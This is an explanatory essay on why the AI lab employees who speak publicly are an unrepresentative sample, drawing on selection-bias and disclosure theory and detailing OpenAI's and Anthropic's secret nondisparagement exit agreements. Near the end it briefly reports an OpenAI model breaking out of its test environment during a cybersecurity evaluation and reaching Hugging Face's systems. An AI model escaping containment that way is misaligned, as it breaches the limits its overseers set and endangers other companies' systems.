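# Which AI Lab Employees Speak Publicly, and What Their Accounts Can Show About the Whole Company

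## Who works at the AI labs and whose views become public

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They publish research papers and safety reports, and their executives give interviews, but outsiders have few ways to learn whether safety tests get the time they need, how managers respond to objections, or how worried the staff are about what they are building. Most of what the public knows about these matters comes from the few employees who chose to talk, many of whom had already left.

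The employees who speak publicly are not a random sample of the staff. Some had more to complain about than their colleagues, some had less to lose, and some spoke because the company chose them to. An outsider who treats their accounts as representative will probably misjudge the company, and it is hard to know in advance whether the judgment will be too favorable or too harsh.

One employee's public statement can have a large effect. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that he was resigning from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible development of AI, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees that month. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million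 views within days, and The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited it with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill.

### Headcounts and speakers

Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). This count comes from the filing Anthropic made before its stock market listing and is the most reliable for any of the labs. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 that year, as Fortune (2026) reported from a Financial Times story with two unnamed sources. Its present size is probably between those two numbers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of much larger companies, and estimates for them, as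 for xAI, are too imprecise to compare with these figures.

When a company grows this much, an insider's knowledge quickly goes out of date. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, counted 770 people at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic, apparently in late 2023. Even if none of them has left, they make up only about a sixth of OpenAI's March 2026 staff and about one in eighteen of Anthropic's. Someone who resigned in early 2024 may accurately describe the company as it was then, but most of its current employees joined later.

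The totals also include sales staff, lawyers and recruiters. The full 5,300 may be the right denominator for a question about morale, but for a question about how the lab tests its models, the denominator should be the few hundred or few thousand people close enough to see the testing.

Very few of these thousands speak publicly. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) centered on an Anthropic researcher who had announced his departure, an OpenAI researcher who had left over ethical concerns, and Hieu Pham, a current OpenAI employee who wrote of finally feeling "the existential threat that AI is posing". In September, Coxon spoke out, and a senior colleague agreed with him. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then publicly questioned the company's commitment to safety. These are eight people out of nearly 10,000 at the two companies. Others also spoke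 that year, but even eighty people would be less than one percent of that total.

The same Axios newsletter added that most people at these companies remain optimistic about steering the technology without damaging society. This may well be true, but the newsletter cites no survey or count, so readers have no obvious way to check it.

### The terms

*Selection bias* is the error that occurs when the people observed differ systematically from the people one wants to know about. Collecting more statements in the same way does not correct it. If worried employees are twenty times as likely to speak as contented ones, a thousand statements will overrepresent worried employees as much as ten would, although the larger sample will look more convincing.

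*Prevalence* is the share of all employees who hold a given view or had a given experience, and it is usually what people want to know. The public accounts they see also depend on the *speaking rate*, the share of employees with that view who state it publicly in a given period. *Differential exit* means that employees with one view of the company leave at a higher rate than employees with another, which changes both who remains inside and who is free to talk.

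Contracts affect how likely employees are to speak publicly. A *nondisclosure agreement*, or NDA, is a promise not to reveal confidential information. A *nondisparagement agreement* is a promise not to criticise the company, even when the criticism is true or based on public facts. A former employee bound only by an NDA could publish an essay calling the lab reckless if it revealed nothing confidential, but the same essay would breach a nondisparagement agreement. OpenAI's exit agreement included both promises for life, with vested shares at risk, according to a passage by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Willison (2024) reposted.

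AI labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares. *Vesting* is the schedule on which granted shares become the employee's own, and the *cliff* is the minimum service before any do. Four years' vesting with a one-year cliff is common in technology companies. Under that schedule, an employee who resigns after eleven months keeps none of the grant. If vesting is monthly after the first year, an employee who resigns after thirteen months keeps about 27 percent. Private companies' shares have no open market, so employees who want cash often wait for a *tender offer*, an organised opportunity to sell shares to investors. After a company lists on a stock exchange, a *lock-up* stops insiders from selling for a set period.

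Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, found from the company's accounts that OpenAI's British arm employed an average of 110 people in 2025 at a total cost of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each, most of it salaries and share awards. The average hides wide differences between junior engineers and star researchers, and the accounting cost of a share award is not the same as cash received. Still, few whistleblowers in other industries have had this much money at stake.

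### From holding a view to being heard

An employee's view passes through several stages before it appears in a newspaper, and at each stage some employees are more likely to drop out than others.

Employees described as "worried" about AI may hold different views. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself warns investors that its products pose existential risks to humanity. An employee who says that AI might be catastrophic is therefore close to the company's own position, while one who says that the company cuts corners on safety is making an accusation against it. Coxon expressed both views when resigning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend), publicly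 replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, though Hubinger himself was staying. Anyone counting "critical insiders" has to specify which view they are counting.

Worried employees do not necessarily leave faster than contented ones. Some do give up money to leave. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon gave up his equity. But other worried employees may stay because they think safety work needs people like them, or because more of their shares will vest soon. Contented employees also leave, to found companies or to take a better offer from a rival.

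Some employees leave because the company forces them out. OpenAI fired three researchers in October 2026. They say it punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) gives both accounts. Whichever side is right, the effect on the public record is partly the same, because the three researchers no longer had a manager to answer to, and they had a grievance and reporters calling.

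Current employees take a risk when they speak publicly. The three researchers argued that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, a claim that OpenAI responded to in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Such fear would make employees seem less worried in public than they are. Contented employees are also underrepresented, because hardly anyone posts a long letter to say they are staying in a job that is going well, and few people would share one.

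Companies fill part of that gap themselves. They decide which employees meet reporters, appear in recruitment videos or speak at conferences, and they have good reason to pick people who like working there and speak well about it. Executives get the most space. OpenAI's leaders laid out their vision for the company in long interviews for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), two months before the October firings. Such accounts can be sincere and informative, but they come from people who have a large stake in the company's reputation and who work at the level where its decisions look most reasonable.

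The last stage is being reported, and very few people get much attention. Coxon's resignation post reached a hundred million views, while most such posts reach only some friends and former colleagues. People who become known are then invited to speak again. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, urged AI whistleblowers to testify on a package of AI bills and asked Coxon to appear on 5 October 2026, alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies. Whistleblowers and company representatives are sensible people to invite to a hearing, but these invitations don't reach engineers who have mixed feelings and don't want to be on television.

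### A lab with 1,000 employees

In an invented example, a lab has 1,000 staff, 100 of whom are seriously worried about how it behaves. The other 900 count as "contented", though some are merely indifferent. Over a year, 30 of the worried employees and 90 of the contented ones leave. Six of the worried employees who leave criticise the lab publicly, as does one who stays. One contented employee who leaves and two who stay praise it publicly.

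| Group | People | Public statements | Speaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, left | 30 | 6 critical | 20% |
| Worried, stayed | 70 | 1 critical | 1.4% |
| Contented, left | 90 | 1 favourable | 1.1% |
| Contented, stayed | 810 | 2 favourable | 0.25% |

Seven of the ten public statements are critical, although a tenth of the staff are worried. Nobody lied, and no newspaper distorted anything. Of the worried, 7 in 100 spoke; of the contented, 3 in 900. The speaking rate of the worried is thus 21 times that of the contented, and this ratio is all one needs to get from the staff to the record:

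odds of critical to favourable statements = (worried ÷ contented) × (speaking rate of worried ÷ speaking rate of contented)

In this example, the ratio is 100/900 × 21, or 7 to 3. Outsiders seldom know the speaking rates they would need to estimate the number of worried staff from the public statements.

The higher exit rate among worried employees, 30 percent against 10 percent for everyone else, explains only part of the result. If the worried had also left at 10 percent, with the speaking rates in the table unchanged, 10 worried leavers would produce two critical statements on average and 90 worried stayers would produce 1.3. With three favourable statements, a little over half the record would still be critical. If the worried left at 30 percent but leaving did not make people more likely to speak, the expected count would fall to 1.4 critical statements and 2.2 favourable ones. The record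 would then be 39 percent critical, and that share would be the same at any exit rate. Departures skew this record only because people speak more after leaving, and because that increase is much larger among the worried.

An outsider's impression of the lab also depends on which speakers they follow. A quarter of the year's 120 leavers were worried, but six of the seven who spoke publicly were critical, compared with one in three speakers among current staff. The departures reduced the worried share of remaining staff from 10 percent to 8 (70 of 880) without anyone changing their mind. This leaves aside new hires, who might raise or lower the share.

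News coverage can change the critical share again. If newspapers carry all seven critical statements and only one of the three favourable ones, seven of the eight that readers see are critical. If the company then arranges for 25 satisfied employees to appear on podcasts and in recruitment videos, and all three favourable statements count as well, the critical share drops to 7 in 35, or 20 percent. With 60 such appearances it would be 10 percent, which matches the true prevalence only by coincidence.

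Pressure on worried employees to stay quiet makes the public accounts of a lab more favourable, as does publicity for contented employees. If a strict exit agreement silences five of the six critics who left, the public hears two critical statements and three favourable ones. If it silences all six, and the one current employee who would have criticised the lab also decides not to speak, the public hears three employees praise the lab and none criticise it, even though 100 of the 1,000 people who worked there that year were seriously worried.

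## Theories of who leaves, who speaks and what silence means

The example of the invented lab used assumed rates for how often worried and contented employees leave or speak. Social scientists have several theories about what determines these rates. They developed the theories to explain the behavior of shoppers, investors, rioters and crime victims, so the theories need some adapting to apply to an AI company.

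### Leaving in place of complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (*exit*), or they can stay and press for change (*voice*). Leaving is fairly certain to benefit them if there is somewhere better to go, whereas complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing, so people with good alternatives tend to leave without much complaint.

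One of Hirschman's main examples was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have made the most trouble had they stayed, switched to lorries. Because the state covered the railway's losses, its managers could do without their business.

For a researcher at a frontier lab, a job offer from a rival is the equivalent of the lorry. If such offers are plentiful, the staff who care most about safety will probably leave early, and internal objections will then probably become rarer even if the company's conduct has not improved. This would be one reason why the worried employees in the invented lab leave at three times the rate of the contented ones.

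Loyalty works against this. Hirschman used the word for an attachment that makes members reluctant to leave even when they could do better elsewhere. Loyal members stay longer and complain more because they expect the organisation can still be fixed. Their complaints also carry more weight if managers believe they might eventually leave. At a lab, an employee who believes in the company's mission may argue with managers for a year or two while the public hears nothing. If this employee then resigns and speaks out, the account will be well informed, but it will come late and from someone whose objections failed. Colleagues whose objections succeeded have less reason to leave or to tell anyone.

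Hirschman also saw that some organisations still affect people who leave them. Parents who move a child to a private school still live among people whom the public schools educate. Someone in this position may stay for fear that things will get worse without them, and Hirschman thought this fear had kept American officials in their posts during the Vietnam War long after they stopped believing in the policy. An employee who thinks that AI endangers everyone is in the same position, since resigning from the lab offers no protection from the danger. That employee might stay to limit the damage, or leave and attack the company from outside, as Coxon did.

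The theory's weakness is that it allows for all of these outcomes without predicting how common each will be. Loyalty can explain a long silence as easily as a loud protest. Psychologists later added a fourth response, *neglect*, in which unhappy employees stay, say nothing and put in less effort. People outside the company can't distinguish these employees from contented ones.

### When silence is bad news

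Most people who leave a lab say nothing about it in public. Economists have worked out when it is justified to infer from silence that someone had nothing to say, mostly by studying sellers who know more than their customers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers should expect whatever a seller withholds to be unfavourable.

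Suppose four labs have run the same safety test and scored 4, 3, 2 and 1, where 4 is best. Each lab can publish its score at no cost, outsiders can check it, and everyone knows that all four labs have a score. If none of them publishes, outsiders will assume each lab scored the average, 2.5. The labs with 4 and 3 look better if they publish, so they do. Outsiders then assume the remaining labs average 1.5, so the lab with 2 publishes too. Outsiders can then infer that the last lab scored 1.

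What outsiders can infer from silence depends on what the silent party wants them to believe. A lab wants to look safe, so its silence about a test suggests a bad result. If a former employee wants to expose the lab, is free to speak and would have access to any proof, but publishes nothing, there is probably little to expose. The same silence from one who wants to defend the lab would suggest that there is little to say in its defence. Outsiders usually don't know whether a silent former employee wants to expose the lab or defend it.

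*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm their firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and appear to have none.

The effect can be large. Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one lab in four never ran the test, for reasons unrelated to how it would have scored. Labs that ran the test and scored below about 33 will stay silent. Half of the silent labs have no result, and their true scores average 50. The other half are hiding results that average about 17. An outsider's best guess for a silent lab is therefore about 33, so every lab with a lower score gains by saying nothing. If all the labs had run the test, and outsiders knew this, the labs hiding low scores would have had to publish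 them.

In Dye's case, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has any news. A secret gag clause puts the public in much the same position, because they cannot tell whether a silent former employee was free to speak. In both cases, outsiders cannot distinguish people who had no choice but to stay silent from those who chose to.

Suppose 100 people leave a lab, 20 of whom saw serious misconduct, and everyone who saw it will speak if free to. With no gag clause, 20 people speak, and outsiders can correctly conclude that the other 80 saw none. Now suppose that half of the leavers have signed a secret gag clause, including half of those who saw misconduct. Ten people speak and 90 are silent. Outsiders who don't know about the clause will conclude that 10 people saw misconduct, half the true number.

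If the lab published the clause and a list of those who had signed it, outsiders could exclude the signers and look only at the 50 people who were free to speak. Ten of them spoke, which gives the correct rate of 20 percent. Keeping the clause secret therefore distorts the estimate more than the clause does. But this correction works only if the signers saw misconduct as often as everyone else, and they may not have, because a company has good reason to press hardest for signatures from the people who know the most.

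Grossman and Milgrom's argument still applies to the company itself. A lab whose exit agreement contains no gag clause would lose almost nothing by publishing the agreement, so outsiders have some reason to suspect a lab that refuses.

All of this assumes that outsiders can check what they hear. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) states that its results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements, and notes that managers learn about their firms partly by reading and drafting budgets. Lab employees also learn much of what they know from internal documents, but a nondisclosure agreement usually stops them from sharing these. A former employee who can only say that testing was rushed may expect the company to deny it and decide that speaking is pointless. Outsiders can then infer little about the lab from that employee's silence, even when no clause forbids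 criticism.

Another assumption of the models is that outsiders notice silence. Investors know which companies have yet to report earnings, but hardly anyone outside a lab has a list of the people who left it last year. Most readers will therefore judge the lab by the few posts they happen to see.

### Why almost nobody or almost everybody signs

Each new signature on a joint letter makes the next one safer, while an employee who writes a critical post alone takes most of the risk. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled choices of this kind, with riots as the main example. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act without waiting for anyone, and someone with a threshold of 30 waits for 30 others. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds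 for joining a strike than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, lab employees with a lot of unvested shares, or with a work visa that depends on the company, would wait for more signatures than colleagues who could easily afford to lose the job.

If F(x) is the share of the staff whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have signed after round t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The letter stops gaining signatures when another round adds nobody, which happens when r = F(r).

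Suppose a lab has 100 employees, ten of whom would never sign a letter criticising it. Each of the other 90 would sign once enough colleagues had, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 89. The employee with threshold 0 signs, then the one with threshold 1, and so on until five people have signed. The remaining potential signers are all waiting for at least six signatures, so no one else signs. Now suppose that one of the two employees with a threshold of 6 has a bad meeting with a manager, which lowers their threshold to 5. That person becomes the sixth signer, the other employee with a threshold of 6 becomes the seventh, and the rest follow until all 90 have signed.

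A journalist could reasonably attribute the letter with five names to a few malcontents and call the one with 90 a revolt, even though the two groups of employees are identical except for one person's threshold, which differs by one. Granovetter concluded more generally that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

Granovetter found that such jumps can also occur without a carefully arranged list of thresholds. He tried 100 people whose thresholds followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the average fixed at 25. When the thresholds were close together, only a few people joined. As the spread increased, the number who joined rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2. A lab could therefore see far more signatures after hiring people who vary more in their willingness to protest, even if the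 average willingness stays the same.

Chance alone can produce large differences between groups. Granovetter imagined a city in which every threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common, and drew crowds of 100 people from it at random. In a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold, everyone would riot. But 37 percent of the random crowds have nobody willing to start, and another 14 percent have one person willing to start but nobody willing to be second. So in just over half of the crowds, at most one person riots. Two labs could recruit from the same pool of engineers and treat them identically, yet only one might produce a mass letter.

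Friendships also affect who joins. Granovetter described a person who will join once half of a crowd of 100 has done so, when only 48 people have. If 15 of this person's 20 friends in the crowd are among the 48, and friends count double, the person perceives the share as 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. A letter that starts in a close-knit research team may therefore spread further than one that starts among people who barely know each other.

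People who act from conscience fit easily into this model, since they have very low thresholds. The model works less well when organisers gather names privately and publish them only once they have enough, because it depends on employees seeing how many others have signed. Granovetter also did not try to explain people's preferences. A threshold of 40 might belong to someone who agrees with the letter but fears for their job, or to someone who has no opinion but does not want to be the only one in the team whose name is missing.

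*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) examines *preference falsification*, the gap between what people want and what they show. People who dislike their government tend to hide their wish for change while the opposition looks weak. This makes the government look more secure than it is, and a small event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger can cause the government's support to collapse. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell later that year, to the surprise of most observers.

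A lab without open critics may have a contented staff, or it may have many worried employees who each think they are almost alone. Preference falsification can also inflate support for a letter. Once most of a team has signed, refusing stands out, so even the November 2023 letter in which nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit may not show what each signer privately thought. The weakness of Kuran's theory is that anyone can claim after a sudden protest that the discontent was there all along. Testing for hidden discontent before a protest would require a survey that protects its respondents.

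### Few reports, or effective threats

In the theories discussed so far, the company does not adjust the risk of speaking in response to what its employees do. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019) models a wrongdoer who uses threats to prevent reports. The model has an agent who may misbehave, a monitor who sees what the agent does and can report it, and a principal who can intervene. At a lab, these might be a manager, an employee and a regulator. The manager does not see the employee's report, but does see whether the regulator intervenes, and can threaten in advance to retaliate if it does.

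If the regulator inspects only after receiving a report, an inspection shows the manager that somebody reported. The manager can then threaten to punish employees specifically for reporting, so a regulator who responds too eagerly to reports may stop receiving them.

The threat of retaliation deters fewer employees from reporting if the regulator also inspects some labs that nobody has reported. If the regulator inspects half of the reported labs and no others, and managers retaliate after every inspection, reporting raises an employee's risk of retaliation from 0 to 50 percent. If it also inspects 30 percent of the unreported labs, reporting raises the risk only from 30 to 50 percent, because employees who stay silent may suffer retaliation too. The drawback is that some of the extra inspections will find nothing. Journalists face a similar problem, because a story printed two days after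 a meeting that three people attended gives the company a short list of suspects.

A well-run lab and an intimidating one can produce the same number of reports. Suppose ten employees at one lab see a manager skip a required test, and five report it. At another lab, 50 employees see managers skip required tests, but threats keep 45 of them quiet, so that lab also has five reports. If a new law protects employees at the second lab and 20 of them report, the number of reports will quadruple and the lab will look worse, even if its managers have begun to behave better.

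Accusations from several people can also be weaker evidence than they seem. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser with several potential victims, where the punishment for conviction is much larger than the gain from the crime. This gives the abuser a reason to limit the number of victims, while each victim is more willing to report if others will too. Someone who has been abused should then expect fewer fellow victims to back up the accusation. The paper finds that reports could become almost worthless as evidence, and that crime would be common. One remedy it proposes is to reduce the punishment, because the heavy penalty is what makes the reports less informative.

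Intimidation probably describes the situation of current employees better than that of former ones. A manager can dismiss or sideline someone who still works at the lab, but has little power over someone who has left, apart from contracts and shares. Even the appearance of retaliation can harm the company, as OpenAI's October firings did.

Some employees will speak even when they expect to lose far more than they gain. Coxon's decision to give up his equity is hard to explain as a financial calculation. Even a few such people can matter a lot when many employees know about the same problem. Suppose that 2 percent of the staff would reveal serious misconduct whatever the consequences, and that threats silence everyone else. If n employees know about it, the chance that at least one of them speaks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 6 percent when three people know and 87 percent when 100 do. Silence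 is therefore better evidence against misconduct that a whole department would have seen than against misconduct agreed on by three people in a meeting. Even the 6 percent may be too high, because managers choose whom to invite to such meetings and can leave out the colleague most likely to object.

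## What exit contracts and share terms required

OpenAI and Anthropic both used secret gag clauses, which make a former employee's silence hard to interpret. OpenAI's are much better documented because former employees leaked the paperwork to Vox journalist Kelsey Piper in May 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "units" of a holding company, which worked much like shares. An employee who resigned in early 2024 received a letter about routine matters such as returning laptops and ending health insurance. In it, OpenAI (2024) also required anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The release was a separate contract with 25 numbered clauses.

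A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, for which companies usually pay severance. Clause 1 of OpenAI's release offered no new money. In return for signing, employees kept the vested units they had already earned.

The nondisparagement agreement was in clause 14. Signers promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements, and it also protected OpenAI's officers, investors and affiliates. Signers could still obey court orders and use their rights under US labor law to act together, and clause 5 let them give information to government agencies. The contract therefore restricted public criticism much more than reports to regulators. Former employees could still praise the company, so the contract could only make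 the public record more favorable.

Under clause 10, signers had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of these people told anyone else. Signers who broke the agreement owed OpenAI damages under clause 11, and might also have had to return the units and pay the company's legal fees. Clause 20 required disputes to go to private arbitration, so even a challenge to the gag clause might have stayed out of public view.

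Clause 24 made the contract void unless the employee signed it within seven days, so employees had less time than the letter's 60 days suggested. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the documents, OpenAI insisted on the seven days. It warned another, who had asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".

OpenAI could make these threats because of the holding company's rules, which employees had accepted when they received their units. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the usual four-year vesting schedule with a one-year cliff. It also cancelled all of a departing employee's units, vested or not, unless the employee signed a general release within 60 days. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left OpenAI free to add a lifelong ban on criticism.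 Few employees seem to have given the release requirement much thought, and a reader who knew the usual meaning of "general release" would have expected only a waiver of legal claims.

The same agreement gave OpenAI other ways to pressure former employees. OpenAI could expel members whose continued membership it judged in good faith to be materially harmful to its interests, and then cancel even their vested units. It could also buy out a former employee at any time for what it considered fair market value. Members needed its consent to transfer their units, and the holding company's manager, an OpenAI entity, decided who could sell in a tender offer.

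One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel the units and sent new documents that would exclude anyone who did not sign from future tender offers. The employee would have kept the units but might have been unable to cash them in for years. So OpenAI could put heavy financial pressure on people while truthfully saying that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

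### Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's replies

The secrecy clause bound only those who signed, so people who refused were the most likely to reveal it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, did not sign when he left OpenAI in 2024. He resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He estimated online that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth, and Time magazine put its value at about $2 million.

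Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say and media attention scared him a little. He also remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. He was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth for a right to criticise the company that he might never use, and few people would do that even if they shared his worries.

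*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 17 May 2024) described the exit agreement, which Piper had seen, and cited Kokotajlo's public confirmation that he had given up his equity to avoid signing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson about this, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

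Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity and repeated that the company had never used it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay.

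Within days, Vox published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. Kwon's name and signature were on the exit letter, which stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. Altman had signed the holding company's agreement in April 2023. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the documents suggested that Altman did know.

The signatures show that Altman approved a contract that let OpenAI cancel vested equity, but they don't settle what he knew. The relevant clause is about fifty pages in and mentions only a release of claims, not criticism. Chief executives often sign long contracts without reading every page. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the letter was short and the condition was easy to see.

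In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov made a stronger accusation. He declared in a court filing that Altman had directly lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit practices and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). People usually take more care in a court declaration than in a social media post. But Markov was then working for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and his declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

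### The release of 23 May 2024

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted the message, which also covered people like Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. OpenAI removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

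A provision is mutual if the company has also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI published no list of the agreements with mutual provisions. In a discussion under the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that they covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, a former employee whom OpenAI had released from his provision, guessed that they covered the people who first left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. If so, the exception applied to few people, but they were among those who knew most about how OpenAI's leaders made decisions. Outsiders should be careful about interpreting what these people leave unsaid about the company.

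OpenAI sent former employees different messages. It told some that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which is weaker than cancelling it. It released one person, who had worked there in 2017, before staff received equity, from only the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation clauses. The secrecy clause seemed to remain in force, so this person thought that even announcing the release might breach it, and asked OpenAI's HR department for permission first. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, questioned the legal status of the email she received, because the contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides.

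According to Piper, people who had signed before 2019 did not always receive an email, but HR reliably released those who asked. The release left all nondisclosure agreements in place. OpenAI had not yet promised to stop threatening to withhold access to tender offers, though a spokesperson expected former employees to remain eligible to sell.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

A few weeks later, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote publicly that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign nondisparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. Anthropic had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June because their routine use conflicted with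 its mission.

McCandlish added that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it, and said Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka called this "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen explicitly barred any mention of the nondisparagement clause. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who had left Anthropic, confirmed that his agreement had been "very explicit" that he could not discuss its existence or terms. He thought McCandlish might not have known about it.

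Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny offering confidential nondisparagement agreements. Nanda reported that the company had released him from his entire agreement. Its position on other signers was less clear. McCandlish had promised not to enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns, and commenters asked whether Anthropic would still enforce them against people who made other criticisms. The company also said it would continue to honor mutual agreements.

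Nanda's account is better evidence about secrecy than McCandlish's first statement, because Nanda had signed one of the agreements and the company's clarification did not contradict him. McCandlish's claim about vested equity seems to have held up, and it marks a large difference between the companies. An Anthropic employee who refused to sign would typically have lost severance worth some weeks or months of salary, while an OpenAI employee who refused risked losing years of pay already earned.

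The two companies probably also silenced different people. OpenAI asked everyone who left with vested units to sign, including those who resigned on good terms. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and at least one employee who left Anthropic in 2023 was never offered an agreement. Anthropic's clause therefore probably covered fewer people, but they had more reason than most to criticise the company.

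### Contracts and whistleblower law in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic say they stopped using nondisparagement clauses in their standard exit paperwork in 2024, though both still hold staff to confidentiality. Jacob Coxon's loss of equity when he left Anthropic in September 2026 does not by itself show that the company brought these clauses back, since anyone who resigns loses unvested shares.

Google DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* also covered their complaint that November. Google's shares are publicly traded, so it has no tender offers to exclude critics from. Meta's and xAI's exit terms do not seem to be public.

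US law limits what such contracts can forbid, mainly when an employee reports to the government. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers from speaking about the risks of its technology, according to ABC News (*OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Senator Chuck Grassley followed up with a letter to Altman on 1 August, asking for the revised agreements and the number of employees who had requested permission to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024).

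OpenAI's exit agreement expressly allowed people to contact government agencies, so that second question is a little surprising. But the complaint also concerned other contracts, including ones employees signed while they still worked there. And an employee who has seven days to read an aggressive legal document may think it forbids more than it does.

Employees also need protection from retaliation, and the law gives them little. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) mainly objects that protections for private-sector workers generally apply to specific kinds of lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worry AI researchers are legal. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear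 whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

California's SB 53 protects some warnings about AI safety, but according to Sayidali and colleagues, the risk must be "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who thinks a model might break into another company's servers would have trouble showing that the danger was that large.

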